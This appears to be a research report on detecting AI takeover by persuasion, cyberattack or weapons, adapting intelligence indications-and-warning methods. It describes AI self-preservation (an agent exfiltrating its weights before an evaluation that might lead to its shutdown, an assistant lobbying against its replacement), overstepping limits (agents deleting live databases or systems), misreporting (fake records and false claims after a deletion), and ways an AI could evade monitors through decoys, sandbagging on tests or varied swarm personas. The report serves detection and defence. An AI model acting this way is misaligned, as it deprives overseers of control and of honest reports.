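# Warning signs of an AI takeover by persuasion, cyberattack or weapons

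## What are the three routes, and what counts as a warning sign?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain so much power over human affairs that people can no longer overrule them. Researchers, companies and some governments are preparing for this possibility, partly because AI systems now work as agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code or sending messages, often with little supervision. Part of that preparation is identifying possible warning signs, which depend on how the AI would try to take over. Three routes recur in the literature: persuading people, breaking into computer systems and obtaining weapons.

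### Misaligned AI, loss of control and takeover

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Developers do not write a modern system's goals into it line by line. They train it, and training can instil something slightly different from what they had in mind. Researchers once trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. (To speak of an AI's goals is to describe what its behaviour tends towards. Whether the system wants anything is another question.)

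The worry that AI systems will seek power rests on instrumental convergence, the argument that a sufficiently goal-directed system will tend to gather resources, keep itself running and resist interference, because these things help with almost any goal. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises this argument. It also distinguishes misalignment from loss of control, in which people can no longer stop, correct or constrain an AI system. A misaligned system may stay under control if the safety measures around it are strong enough.

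Definitions of loss of control vary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that people have no clear path to regaining control, and it covers both AI systems that actively undermine control and people who passively hand it over. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, also found disagreement about speed. Some writers expect a quick and open takeover, and others expect weaknesses to accumulate slowly. Takeover is narrower than loss of control because the AI has to gain the power that people lose. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), enough disruption by AI could leave people without control even if no AI had acquired it. Neither that kind of disruption nor a slow slide into dependence requires a plan, so there might be no preparations to detect.

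Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, sorted possible harms from AI into three degrees by severity (how many people suffer, and how much) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). A Deviation costs little to contain, such as when a coding system wipes a company's database despite instructions to change nothing. The upper limit for a Deviation is about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from a 2011 US government risk assessment. Bounded loss of control does great damage that people can eventually stop. In one published scenario, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, severely slowing work at hospitals and ports. Strict loss of control is permanent, and the main example is human extinction. The group searched 130 works and found 12 scenarios concrete enough to estimate their cost, of which eight were Bounded and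 four were Strict. Because the group used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, the degrees in practice rank scenarios by expected cost. The group does not count Deviations as loss of control, but accepts that some may be early warnings of something worse.

### Persuasion, computers, weapons

Arguments for a sudden takeover typically leave out the concrete physical steps, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). Anyone who wants advance warning needs to know those steps. One way to fill them in is to ask what the AI would need from outside itself. A persuasion-led route relies mostly on human cooperation. A cyber-led route relies on access to computers, and a weapons-led route relies on physical force or the threat of it.

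Suppose an AI chat assistant has millions of users and its developer plans to replace it. The assistant starts telling users, a little differently each time, that replacing it would be a mistake. It opens social media accounts under invented names to argue the same thing, and it raises money for a campaign group whose human members don't know who started it. Politicians take up the cause. An engineer who has come to trust the assistant gives it access it should not have. TakeoverBench's web page *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* sketches this route in one line and presents it as one of many ways an AI could take over, which seems the right way to treat it.

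The more persuasive an AI system is, the smaller and harder to detect its campaign could be. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) considers the extreme case of a system that could reliably convince most people of any view in a single conversation, and calls for research into early warning signs of such abilities. A system like that might need to talk to only a handful of employees, which an opinion poll would not detect.

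*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control, gives a detailed scenario for the cyber-led route. An agent inside a leading laboratory faces an evaluation that may lead to its modification or shutdown. Over several weeks it files plausible requests for more compute, meaning the chips and chip-hours that AI systems run on. It uses compromised credentials to copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to outside cloud servers. By the time researchers notice the unusual compute use and try to isolate the agent, several copies are running elsewhere. The copies pay for more compute from cryptocurrency accounts, which they fund by collecting rewards that companies offer for reports of software flaws. The study also describes a quieter version, in which an agent doesn't need to steal any weights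 because it can rent access to a commercial model. It estimates that running a highly active agent this way would cost around $75 a day.

An AI attempting a takeover with weapons would need people or machines to do the physical work. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Karnofsky (2024) pictured future AI systems as remote workers, able to converse, plan and write code but unable to do jobs that need physical presence. Such a system could, for example, register a small biotechnology company, order equipment and made-to-order DNA from commercial suppliers, and hire a contract laboratory by email, whose technicians would believe they were working on a vaccine. Once a dangerous pathogen existed, the system could threaten governments with it or have it released. An AI could instead take over existing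 weapons. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* mentions autonomous weapons that AIs might use with no person involved. An AI that seized those would not need to buy anything, and its traces would look like those of a computer intrusion.

An AI can't complete any of these scenarios using only a computer it already controls. The steps in the table leave traces because they need something or someone outside that computer.

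| Route | Steps that reach outside the AI | Who might hold a record |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion-led | Opening accounts; contacting people; raising and spending money; getting people to vote, lobby or grant access | Social media companies, chatbot providers, banks, pollsters, employers |
| Cyber-led | Entering systems; using other people's credentials; moving data out; running copies on outside chips | Victims' security teams, cloud companies, providers of AI models |
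| Weapons-led | Buying materials and equipment; hiring people; laboratory work or seizure of existing weapons; release or attack | Suppliers, DNA synthesis companies, laboratories, armed forces, health authorities |

A trace helps only if somebody can access and recognise it. Bollinger and colleagues warn that the technical literature describes which traces agents could produce but does not establish how many last long enough for an investigator to read. They add that a capable agent can escape notice by looking normal, without having to be invisible.

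The three routes are pure cases that make comparison easier, and a real takeover might well combine them. When Stix and colleagues classified published scenarios, they grouped them by outcome because most involved several mechanisms that could not be cleanly separated.

### Three things that people call a warning sign

Writers on AI risk use "warning sign" for a capability that a system shows in a test, bad behaviour by a model, and activity in the world that is part of a plan. These meanings are easy to confuse, and the quality of the evidence differs for each.

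Karnofsky's paper is an early and clear example of treating capabilities as warning signs. It discusses if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model can do X, protections Y must be in place", even if that means delay. Karnofsky uses the term "tripwires" for the capabilities that trigger such a promise, and he proposed six. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: coaching a non-expert to produce and release one, and raising a moderately resourced state programme to the level of a well-funded team of top experts. The third is dramatically increasing the number of minds or votes that professional persuaders can change per dollar. Two more concern cyber operations: raising a moderately resourced state to the level of the best intelligence services, and greatly speeding up the discovery of valuable software flaws. The last is automating AI research, which could accelerate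 all the others.

Karnofsky listed a capability only if it carried a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. He paired the tripwires with "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in principle. In one, the model would guide an amateur through an entire safe task as difficult as making such a weapon. He presented all this as a sketch, without detailed evidence for each threat. He wrote that crossing the persuasion tripwire could be "a general warning sign" of more extreme abilities, including a rogue AI's ability to manipulate its own developer's staff. This warning sign concerns what a model could do and doesn't show whether a person or an AI is doing it.

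Some warning signs are bad behaviour by the model itself. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, lists seven such behaviours: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of wrongly learned goals, and gradual drift away from aligned behaviour. The paper uses "indicators" for the behaviours worth watching for and "indications" for documented cases of them.

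The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, analysed more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts of chatbot conversations and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. Bollinger and colleagues, who draw on this work, caution that these are anomalies in transcripts and logs, not evidence of AI systems operating on their own in the wild. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 experimental studies of models that predated mid-2025 and were already a generation old at the time of writing. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence, not an estimate of the odds. Their main criticism was that the test settings were artificial, and no study scored high on whether its findings would carry over to real use.

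The remaining kind of warning sign is activity in the world, such as accounts that all start promoting the same message, credentials that turn up in the wrong hands, or an order that makes no sense for the company placing it. In this report, "sign" on its own means activity of this kind. People with no access to the model can look for it, and it comes from something already under way, but most of it has an innocent explanation. Lists for outside observers also tend to mix the different senses of "warning sign". Bollinger and colleagues name 12 observable traces. The first is transcripts in which users report manipulative or disobedient models, and the third is network traffic to the companies that run AI models for paying customers. They could not check the list against a real case of an AI system beyond human control, because nobody had confirmed one as of June 2026.

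### An AI acting alone, or a person using one

Harmful activity in the world could be a person's plan or an AI's. In misuse, a person has the harmful aim and uses the AI as a tool, whereas a misaligned AI could attempt a takeover without any person wanting one. Many cases would fall in between. One practitioner whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed expected many incidents in which a person gives an agent a broad task and the agent carries it out by means that nobody authorised. People might also release a highly agentic system on purpose, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes under loss of control.

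An AI agent and a human criminal leave the same traces because they use many of the same accounts, networks and communication services. A supplier who receives an order by email cannot tell whether a person or an AI wrote it. The victim of a cyberattack may also be able to tell little about the attacker. In July 2026, an intruder broke into the data-processing systems of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attacker used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses, then gained higher privileges and moved through the internal network, taking tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI-agent system was responsible but that it did not know which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The company learned only the following week that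 the agent was OpenAI's, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI's models had broken out of a testing environment.

So Hugging Face was right about the kind of attacker, but its own records could not show anything more. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) attributes this difficulty to the evidence being split between the victim and the model's provider. The victim sees the harmful actions, the accounts and the traffic. The provider holds the logs that tie those actions to a session and a customer, but it has no efficient way to find the right session from a victim's report. Human attackers create the same difficulty. At least for now, defenders can also learn little from past attacks about how to tell human and AI attackers apart. A cybersecurity practitioner told Bollinger and colleagues that security teams do not track whether an attack involved AI, since it makes no difference to stopping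 it.

It is possible to know that an agent did something without knowing why. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a review of incidents, therefore rates confidence in each separately. For an OpenAI incident during training, which involved a leaked API key (a password that software uses) and fabricated data, it rates confidence that an autonomous agent acted as high and confidence about the cause as low. Explanations can also change. In July 2026, Anthropic attributed a group of incidents involving its own models mainly to the surrounding software and operations, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. By September it had judged this reasoning biased, but the finding that agents had carried out the actions did not change.

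Defenders can fix a network vulnerability without knowing whether a person or an AI model was behind the attack. Officials need to know which it was before they choose between arresting a person and switching off a model, and they will often depend on logs that only the model's provider holds.

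## How do intelligence analysts turn signs into warnings, and does it work for AI?

Intelligence services have long had to judge whether activity that looks ordinary, such as an army exercise near a border, is preparation for an attack. Around 1948, American intelligence agencies began listing things the Soviet Union might do before starting a war, so that analysts would know what to look for. These lists grew into a method known as indications and warning. Researchers have recently applied it, or something close to it, to AI systems that might escape human control.

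### From an imagined attack to a watch list

In *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, a 1959 article for the CIA's in-house journal, Patton defined an indicator as a major action that the Soviet Union had to take before it was ready for war. This definition excludes preparations that are merely useful, because an attacker can skip them.

To draw up a list of warning signs, analysts imagine the attack and work backwards. A bomber strike on the United States would require tanker aircraft and long-range bombers at forward bases, so a large movement of either goes on the list. They then ask who could see each sign. Patton wanted separate lists for different observers. Embassy staff in Moscow, for instance, might notice closed underground stations and fire engines missing from their usual places, which could confirm a suspicion that the city was preparing for war.

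When analysts found one major indication, they asked collectors in the field to look for the others that should accompany it. As more of these appeared, analysts gave officials firmer warnings. They might at first express only unease, and later warn that war could be imminent if certain other things happened. In the last warning, they would say that an attack was coming.

Patton's procedure largely ends when the warning reaches the government, but later versions also plan the response. In *Applying Indications and Warning Frameworks to Cyber Incidents*, Lilly, Ablon and colleagues (2019) adapted the classic methods because governments were mostly reacting to cyberattacks after they happened. They tried their approach on a phishing campaign that APT29, a Russian hacking group, ran against American agencies, think tanks and businesses in November 2018. Three of the same researchers also worked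 on *Operationalizing Cyberspace as a Military Domain* (Ablon, Binnendijk and colleagues, 2019), a paper for NATO that gives detailed steps. NATO would first decide which systems matter most, since it detects about 550 million suspicious events a day and cannot pursue them all. It would then list the most likely attackers, write scenarios, break these into observable indicators, find at least one regularly updated source for each indicator, and rehearse who does what when a warning arrives.

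The table works through the method for an AI agent that plans to copy itself out of a laboratory.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Imagine the plan | The agent sends its weights to rented servers and runs there |
| Derive the preparations | It needs a login, a way to move a very large file, and money for chips |
| Choose indicators | Use of credentials that nobody gave the agent; large unexplained transfers |
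| Assign collection | The laboratory's security team logs transfers; the cloud company checks new customers |
| Set thresholds | One odd transfer prompts a check; a transfer plus misused credentials raises an alarm |
| Tie each threshold to a response | For a check, someone asks the agent's operator; for an alarm, security staff suspend the agent |

Such a list covers only attacks that someone has imagined. Ablon and colleagues add that most cyber indicators come from past attacks, although the most useful ones would warn of the next attack.

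*Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) condenses a once-classified textbook that Grabo wrote after some 25 years as an American warning analyst. She valued indicator lists mainly for what analysts learned by writing them. Even a major crisis involves only a small fraction of the actions on a list, and collectors see fewer still. Ticking off items, she wrote, "has never produced warning, and it never will." She preferred a chronology that orders every odd event by the date it happened, because reports can arrive weeks late and in the wrong order. The chronology may show that events that seemed unrelated when reported started at the same time.

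She also explained why analysts gave up one of Patton's ideas. He had sorted indicators into four stages, from long-range preparations to those immediately before an attack, hoping to judge how close war was. But some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been at the border since early May, while the Soviet Union made all its preparations for invading Hungary in 1956 within a few days. The same preparation could therefore come months before an attack or only days before it.

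### Why warnings fail

The best-known study of a warning failure is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages before the attack of December 1941, but it still came as a surprise. Wohlstetter distinguished signals, which pointed to the attack, from noise, which pointed somewhere else or nowhere. In September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships lay in each. At the time, this was one of many Japanese requests about ships in many ports, and it looks like a clear sign of the attack only in hindsight. There was also strong evidence of a coming attack in Southeast Asia, which did take place. Wohlstetter concluded that the Americans had the relevant information but failed to anticipate the attack because they also had too much irrelevant information.

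Better sorting of the evidence would have helped at Pearl Harbor but not in Berlin, where the crucial evidence was missing. Grabo reviewed the evidence from before August 1961, when East Germany closed the border inside Berlin, and found that it had pointed to a different and milder measure. In 1962, no rumour reached the West from inside the Soviet Union that it was sending thousands of troops and whole missile units to Cuba. Western analysts noticed something unusual only because the force had to travel by ship.

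The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable. He blamed major failures mainly on leaders' psychology, since leaders often dismiss correct estimates. In his view, the usual remedies, such as appointing a devil's advocate or always analysing the worst case, either are impractical for busy leaders or create new problems. For example, worst-case analysis misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, and after enough false alarms officials stop listening. Even a correct warning can look false afterwards if the attacker calls off the attack because it has lost the advantage of surprise.

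Betts wrote about governments, but his argument would apply equally well to an AI company. A company that would lose money by suspending its best agent has a strong reason to prefer an innocent explanation for the agent's warning signs, and better monitoring would not remove that reason.

Grabo thought indications and warning had a good record, and reported that analysts who used it had foreseen both North Korea's attack on the South in 1950 and China's later intervention. But memorable cases alone can't show how often the method succeeds, because a success rate also has to count false alarms. A monograph from National Intelligence University (2024) found that the profession still had no agreed definition of warning and no theory of how to do it. The method gives people who apply it to AI a disciplined way to think, but nobody has established how accurate it is.

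### What one sign is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a sign should change a judgement. In its simplest form it uses odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the sign is if the threat is real than if it is not.

Suppose that 1 company in 1,000 has an AI agent that is secretly copying itself elsewhere. Unusual outgoing traffic appears in 80% of those companies and in 5% of the others, so the likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 5 = 16. The odds that a company has such an agent start at 1 to 999. Seeing the traffic raises them to 16 to 999, a probability of about 1.6%.

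The figure is much lower than most people expect because of the base rate, which is how common the threat is to begin with. Among 100,000 companies, 100 would have such an agent, and 80 of these would show the sign. Another 4,995 companies, 5% of the remaining 99,900, would show it too. A security team that investigated every alert would find something harmless about 98 times out of 100.

If the team finds a second, independent sign of equal strength, such as an unexplained payment to a cloud company, it can multiply the odds by 16 again. The odds become 256 to 999, a probability of about 20%. Independent here means that seeing one sign makes the other no more likely within the group of real cases, and likewise within the group of innocent ones.

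But signs often share a cause. For example, a product launch would increase both traffic and cloud spending. Suppose that 60% of innocent companies with unusual traffic also have an odd payment, compared with 80% of the real cases. The second likelihood ratio is then only 80 ÷ 60, or about 1.3, and the probability rises from 1.6% to 2.1%. A team that assumed the signs were independent would report 20%, about ten times too high. If the second sign is just another report of the first, it doesn't change the probability.

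A low probability can still justify a cheap response. If a check costs $10,000 and would prevent a loss of $10 million, it pays for itself whenever the probability of that loss is above 0.1%. Suspending every agent in the company would need much stronger evidence, so each response should have its own threshold.

The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are hard to estimate. People can measure the 5% by watching ordinary companies. The 80% has to come from simulations or reasoning, because no confirmed AI takeover attempt exists to measure. The starting probability is a matter of judgement, and the result depends heavily on it. The same two independent signs give 72% if the starting probability is 1 in 100, but about 0.3% if it is 1 in 100,000, so two careful analysts could agree about every sign and still disagree about whether to raise the alarm.

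Grabo saw the same difficulty in intelligence work. She reported that somebody later applied Bayes' rule to what analysts had known in mid-November 1950 and got odds of 3 to 1 that China would intervene in Korea on a large scale. She thought the analysts who knew the evidence best would have said as much as 5 to 1 at the time. But she distrusted such reconstructions because they tend to leave out the irrelevant reports that analysts had to read alongside the useful ones. She also expected analysts who disliked the answer to adjust their inputs until they felt comfortable. She valued the method for making people judge each piece of evidence separately and find out where they disagreed, which it does even when the numbers are guesses.

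### Three attempts to do this for AI

The Institute for Security and Technology's framework is the one that borrows most openly from military practice. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues drew their seven indicators partly from four closed meetings with AI companies and researchers and from two crisis exercises. They then defined warning levels from 0 to 5:

- **Level 0:** nobody has observed any of the indicators.
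- **Level 1:** they appear only in research or controlled tests.
- **Level 2:** isolated incidents occur in real use, or several research findings point to the same indicator.
- **Level 3:** multiple incidents in real use show a consistent pattern.
- **Level 4:** incidents are widespread, three or more indicators converge in one case, and there is evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm.
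- **Level 5:** control has fundamentally failed, corrections don't work, and harm is occurring on a large scale.

The scale gives technical staff and executives a shared vocabulary, which was one of its purposes, but it has problems as a measure. In 2025, a coding assistant wiped a company's database, then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. The paper connects this behaviour with three indicators (deception, self-preservation and scheming) and calls the event isolated and quickly contained. An isolated incident belongs at Level 2, but this one combined the three indicators with concealment and measurable harm, which meets most of the criteria for Level 4. The levels also depend on the number of incidents, which will grow with the use of AI even if each system becomes safer. A rate, such as incidents per million tasks, would avoid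 this.

A deeper difference is that Patton's indicators were things an attacker had to do, while Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define theirs as behaviours that "could signal progression" towards loss of control. An AI system could show several of these behaviours for years without trying to take over, and gradual drift in behaviour isn't a step in a plan.

Bollinger and colleagues stay closer to the original by starting from two threat models. In the first, a power-seeking agent escapes from a laboratory and gathers resources. In the second, which they call institutional compromise, an organisation deploys an agent for legitimate work, and the agent gradually exceeds what anyone intended while its operators check it less and less. They consider the second more urgent because today's AI systems already have the capabilities it requires. They give the example of a coding agent at Amazon Web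 Services that was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025. It decided to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage.

Researchers used the literature and 14 interviews with specialists to rate 12 observable traces for feasibility and for value in detection. Only two got the top rating on both, users' transcripts of misbehaving models and work that doesn't fit the task. Work doesn't fit the task when the agent does far more than it needs to or applies a government-level technique to a trivial goal. Traffic to the companies that run AI models scored high for value and medium for feasibility.

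These ratings are the closest any of the frameworks comes to a likelihood ratio, but they are expert opinions. To use the second trace in Bayes' rule, an analyst would need to know how often harmless agents overdo a task. They may do so very often, since enthusiastic agents are common. Bollinger and colleagues also accept that analysts cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence from public sources alone.

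The third attempt, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), has the most data. It borrows from criminology the idea that serious wrongdoing takes a motive, an ability and weak supervision. It divides these three factors into 13 aspects, such as self-preservation, cyber capability and deception, and measures them with 29 sets of tests. It then multiplies the three overall scores, on the assumption that loss of control needs all three factors at once. A model with scores of 0.8 for motive, 0.8 for capability and 0.1 for evading monitors would get 0.064, although its average is 0.57.

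To test whether the score predicts failures, researchers built 20 simulated scenarios with 20 variations each. A test counted as a failure only if the model completed the harmful objective and a second AI model, reviewing the record afterwards, missed it. Across 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation fell to 0.57 for individual scenarios. Capability alone did not explain the results. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 have similar capabilities, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often because it evaded the monitor more often.

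This is a test of prediction, which the other two frameworks lack, but its result is limited. With 13 models, a standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.84 runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, and five of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. The researchers also built each scenario from one motive, one capability and one form of evasion, the same three components that make up the score. So the study shows that short tests can predict how models behave in longer, more resource-intensive simulations, but whether those simulations predict behaviour in the real world is still unknown.

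### Do the frameworks separate the three routes?

Cold War analysts had a similar problem, because the same preparations could precede different kinds of conflict. In the early 1960s, Ramsey and Boerner's *A Study in Indications Methodology* tested whether patterns of indicators could tell seven kinds of hostile action apart. Five experienced judges rated 28 of the 123 indicators on the official list, using a scale from −2 to +2 for how strongly each indicator counted against or supported each kind of action. The final analysis used eight of the 28.

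Surprise attack, pre-emptive attack and escalation from a smaller war each had a distinctive pattern, whereas limited war and guerrilla war looked nearly the same. The experiment measured the judges' opinions, so it shows which actions experts expected to look different. It also shows that a framework needs a weight for each indicator under each alternative to tell the alternatives apart. An indicator with the same weight for two alternatives can't help anyone choose between them.

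None of the AI frameworks has such weights for persuasion-led, cyber-led and weapons-led takeovers. The table shows the nearest that each comes.

| Framework | Persuasion-led | Cyber-led | Weapons-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Manipulation; deception | Unauthorised acquisition of resources | Nothing specific |
| Bollinger and colleagues | Transcripts of manipulative behaviour | Unexpected connections and copies; traffic to model providers | Nothing specific |
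| Huang and colleagues | Persuasion, as a way to evade monitors | Cyber capability | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capability |

Even these matches are loose. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count recruiting people through manipulation as a form of resource acquisition, so a single indicator covers both persuasion and intrusion. Bollinger and colleagues' two threat models differ in how humans lose control of an AI, and leave open how it would then gain power. The traces they look for include procurement records, but as evidence that an institution is handing over decisions, and a DNA order would not stand out in them.

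Huang and colleagues come closest, since they score cyber and weapons capabilities separately. However, a model that is good at hacking and poor at biology could get the same combined score as one with the opposite strengths. The separate scores are more informative, but many frontier models have several of these capabilities, and a test result can't show which one a model is using.

This is partly because all three frameworks are meant to detect whether people are losing control, and a company that finds one of its agents misbehaving can suspend it without knowing which route it is taking. An outsider who can't switch the agent off needs to know the route to decide whether to call a bank, a cloud company or a DNA supplier.

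### An opponent with no history that may have read the list

Grabo named three sources for an indicator list: logic and long precedent, knowledge of the opponent's doctrine, and the opponent's behaviour in a recent crisis. The last was especially valuable. Analysts revised their lists of Soviet preparations after watching the invasion of Czechoslovakia. As far as anyone knows, no misaligned AI has attempted a takeover, so critics can fairly say that the AI lists are based on imagination.

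One reply is that analysts can deduce many warning signs by logic. An AI that runs on chips needs chips whatever its goals, just as any army needs supplies whatever its doctrine. Patton's colleagues had the same problem in 1959, when they had no satisfactory list of signs for Soviet missiles, and they expected to fill the gap by studying how American missile crews prepared. AI researchers can do something similar by running models in contained simulations, as Huang and colleagues did. Real incidents such as the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face also show what an autonomous intrusion looks like to the victim.

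These replies seem to me to justify having a list, though not much confidence in the weights on it.

Grabo warned that even a good record goes out of date, and that China's conduct in 1950 did not reliably predict how it would act later. AI developers replace their models every few months, so evidence about one model's behavior goes out of date much faster than evidence about an army's.

The other objection is that the AI may know what people are watching for. Cold War analysts kept their lists secret, and the CIA released Patton's article only in 1995. The AI lists are public, and developers train models on text from the internet. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite evidence that some models change their behaviour when they detect a test. A model that hid its abilities during testing could lower its score in a framework like Huang and colleagues'.

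Bayes' rule shows how much damage this could do. Suppose an AI learns to avoid the unusual traffic in the earlier example, so that the sign appears in only 5% of real cases, the same rate as among innocent companies. The likelihood ratio then falls from 16 to 1, and analysts learn nothing from the sign's presence or absence. An AI could also create decoys by causing unusual traffic at innocent companies. If this raised their rate from 5% to 40%, the ratio would fall from 16 to 2, and seeing the sign would raise the probability only from 0.1% to 0.2%. Grabo feared that formal use of Bayes' rule might make analysts easier to deceive, because seeing through a deception can mean rejecting a whole body of evidence that looks reliable.

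The best defence is to favour signs that an attacker can't easily avoid. Ramsey and Boerner suggested grouping indicators by how easily the Soviet bloc could manipulate them. Bollinger and colleagues apply a similar test when they give a low value to activity at an inhuman pace, since an agent can slow down. An agent that needs a lot of computing power can't as easily do without chips. The Soviet Union hid its preparations for Cuba at home but still had to send the force by ship. Defenders can also publish their general method and keep exact thresholds private, as banks do with fraud checks.

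Evading detection also slows an attacker down and limits its options. An AI that moves data slowly, rents few chips and avoids well-run suppliers gives people more time to discover its plan by other means. This argument is strongest for plans that need a lot of hardware or material, and weakest for persuasion, which might take only a few ordinary-looking conversations.

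## Can AI-run accounts working together be told apart from real people?

In a takeover by persuasion, one AI system could run thousands of accounts that seem to belong to different people. Platforms and researchers already search for accounts that secretly work together, using methods they developed on campaigns run by people and simple bots. These methods work well on conspicuous campaigns but often miss subtle ones. They also show only that accounts are acting alike, which real fans and activists do too.

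### How investigators find coordinated accounts

A single fake account can look ordinary, so investigators compare accounts with each other. They assume that genuine users differ somewhat in what they post and when, an assumption that *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) calls central to this kind of detection. If a group of accounts lacks those differences, one operator may be running them all.

Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) use a typical version of the method in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*. They record the posts, hashtags and links that each account shares, compute how similar each pair of accounts is, and draw a network that connects similar accounts. Rare items count for more, since two people who share an obscure blog post have more in common than two people who share the day's biggest news story. Other researchers also record timing and wording.

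Here is a small example with four accounts.

| Account | Links it shared |
|---|---|
| A | Big news story, obscure blog post 1, obscure blog post 2 |
| B | Big news story, obscure blog post 1, obscure blog post 2, cat video |
| C | Big news story, football result |
| D | Big news story, recipe |

The weight of a link is ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that shared the link. The news story gets 0.69, each blog post 1.10, and each of the other links 1.61. The squared weights of the links that A and B share add up to 2.89. Their similarity is this sum divided by the "length" of each account, which is the square root of the sum of all its squared weights. The lengths are 1.70 for A and 2.34 for B, so the similarity is 2.89 ÷ (1.70 × 2.34), or about 0.73. Accounts that shared exactly the same links would score 1. Every other pair here scores between 0.12 and 0.16,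 so the only strong line in the network joins A and B.

That line could still be a coincidence. Suppose two accounts each share 10 links and have 3 in common. If each had picked at random from 1,000 equally popular links, an overlap that large would occur in about 1 pair in 12,000. If both had picked from the 30 links in that day's news, it would occur in about 3 pairs in 4. Silva and colleagues therefore compare each real pair with simulated accounts that are equally active but draw their items at random from everything people shared. In data from a Cuban operation, they found two pairs with a similarity of about 0.74. Chance would produce a score that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the busier one.

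A thousand accounts form 499,500 pairs, so about 40 pairs would share three links by chance even if the probability for each pair were only 1 in 12,000. Investigators therefore look for dense clusters, because five accounts that all overlap with each other are much harder to explain by chance than two. A person can then read the accounts' posts and check where they came from.

Silva and colleagues tested eight variants of their method on nine operations that platforms had already identified. The data covered about 152,000 accounts, including ordinary users. On average, the best variant ranked a random campaign account as more suspicious than a random ordinary one about 75% of the time (an AUC of 0.75), compared with 50% for guessing. Its AUC was close to 1 for a Venezuelan operation but 0.34 for an Iranian one, where ordinary accounts tended to look more coordinated than the campaign accounts.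 The method could not score about half of the roughly 10,000 campaign accounts because they did not share enough items.

These are also campaigns that platforms had caught, so the test can't show how many others they missed.

### AI swarms

An AI swarm is a set of AI-run accounts or agents that keep separate identities and work towards one aim. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) gives a stricter definition, in which the agents keep their identities and memories over time, coordinate while varying tone and content, adapt to responses as they arrive, need little human supervision, and can work across platforms. The paper is an argument about what such systems could do, and it presents most of the harms as conditional. It points out that most detectors look for suspicious similarity, while a language model can give every account its own slang,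 interests and schedule.

Nobody has clear evidence of a fully autonomous swarm running an influence campaign at scale, according to Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a study of the risks for Africa. They describe a ladder with four levels:

1. People use AI to write or translate posts.
2. People direct a set of AI-written personas.
3. Agents adjust messages and targets themselves, with less supervision.
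4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals.

The study predicts that mixed operations will come first, with AI supplying volume and local people supplying trusted accounts and cultural knowledge. This forecast is based on published research and two cases, Mali and Ethiopia, and includes no measurements of swarms. The study's most useful observation for detection is that a lack of data in many African languages makes AI models weaker and their fake personas clumsier, but also weakens the software that would catch them. An attacker can also get around the clumsiness by hiring a local speaker.

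Some of the same researchers had no real swarm to study, so they simulated one. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) created a social network of 10,000 simulated civilians, all played by a language model. In half of the runs, they added 1,000 AI operators and a manager that privately sent them instructions. They ran 13 matched pairs of simulations for each of two designs. In the first, the operators promoted trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and both opinions moved about 0.13 points further on a ten-point scale than without operators. In the second, the operators attacked public institutions, and trust fell by an extra 0.34 points.

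The researchers warn that these numbers are not estimates of real persuasion. Their model assumes that civilians can change their opinions after seeing a persuasive post, so some change was built in. The operators also made up one in eleven accounts, a far larger share than a campaign on a major platform could expect. The study shows that current AI models can run a campaign through ten planned phases and leave a complete record. The researchers did not test whether a detector could pick out the operators.

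### What a language model can hide

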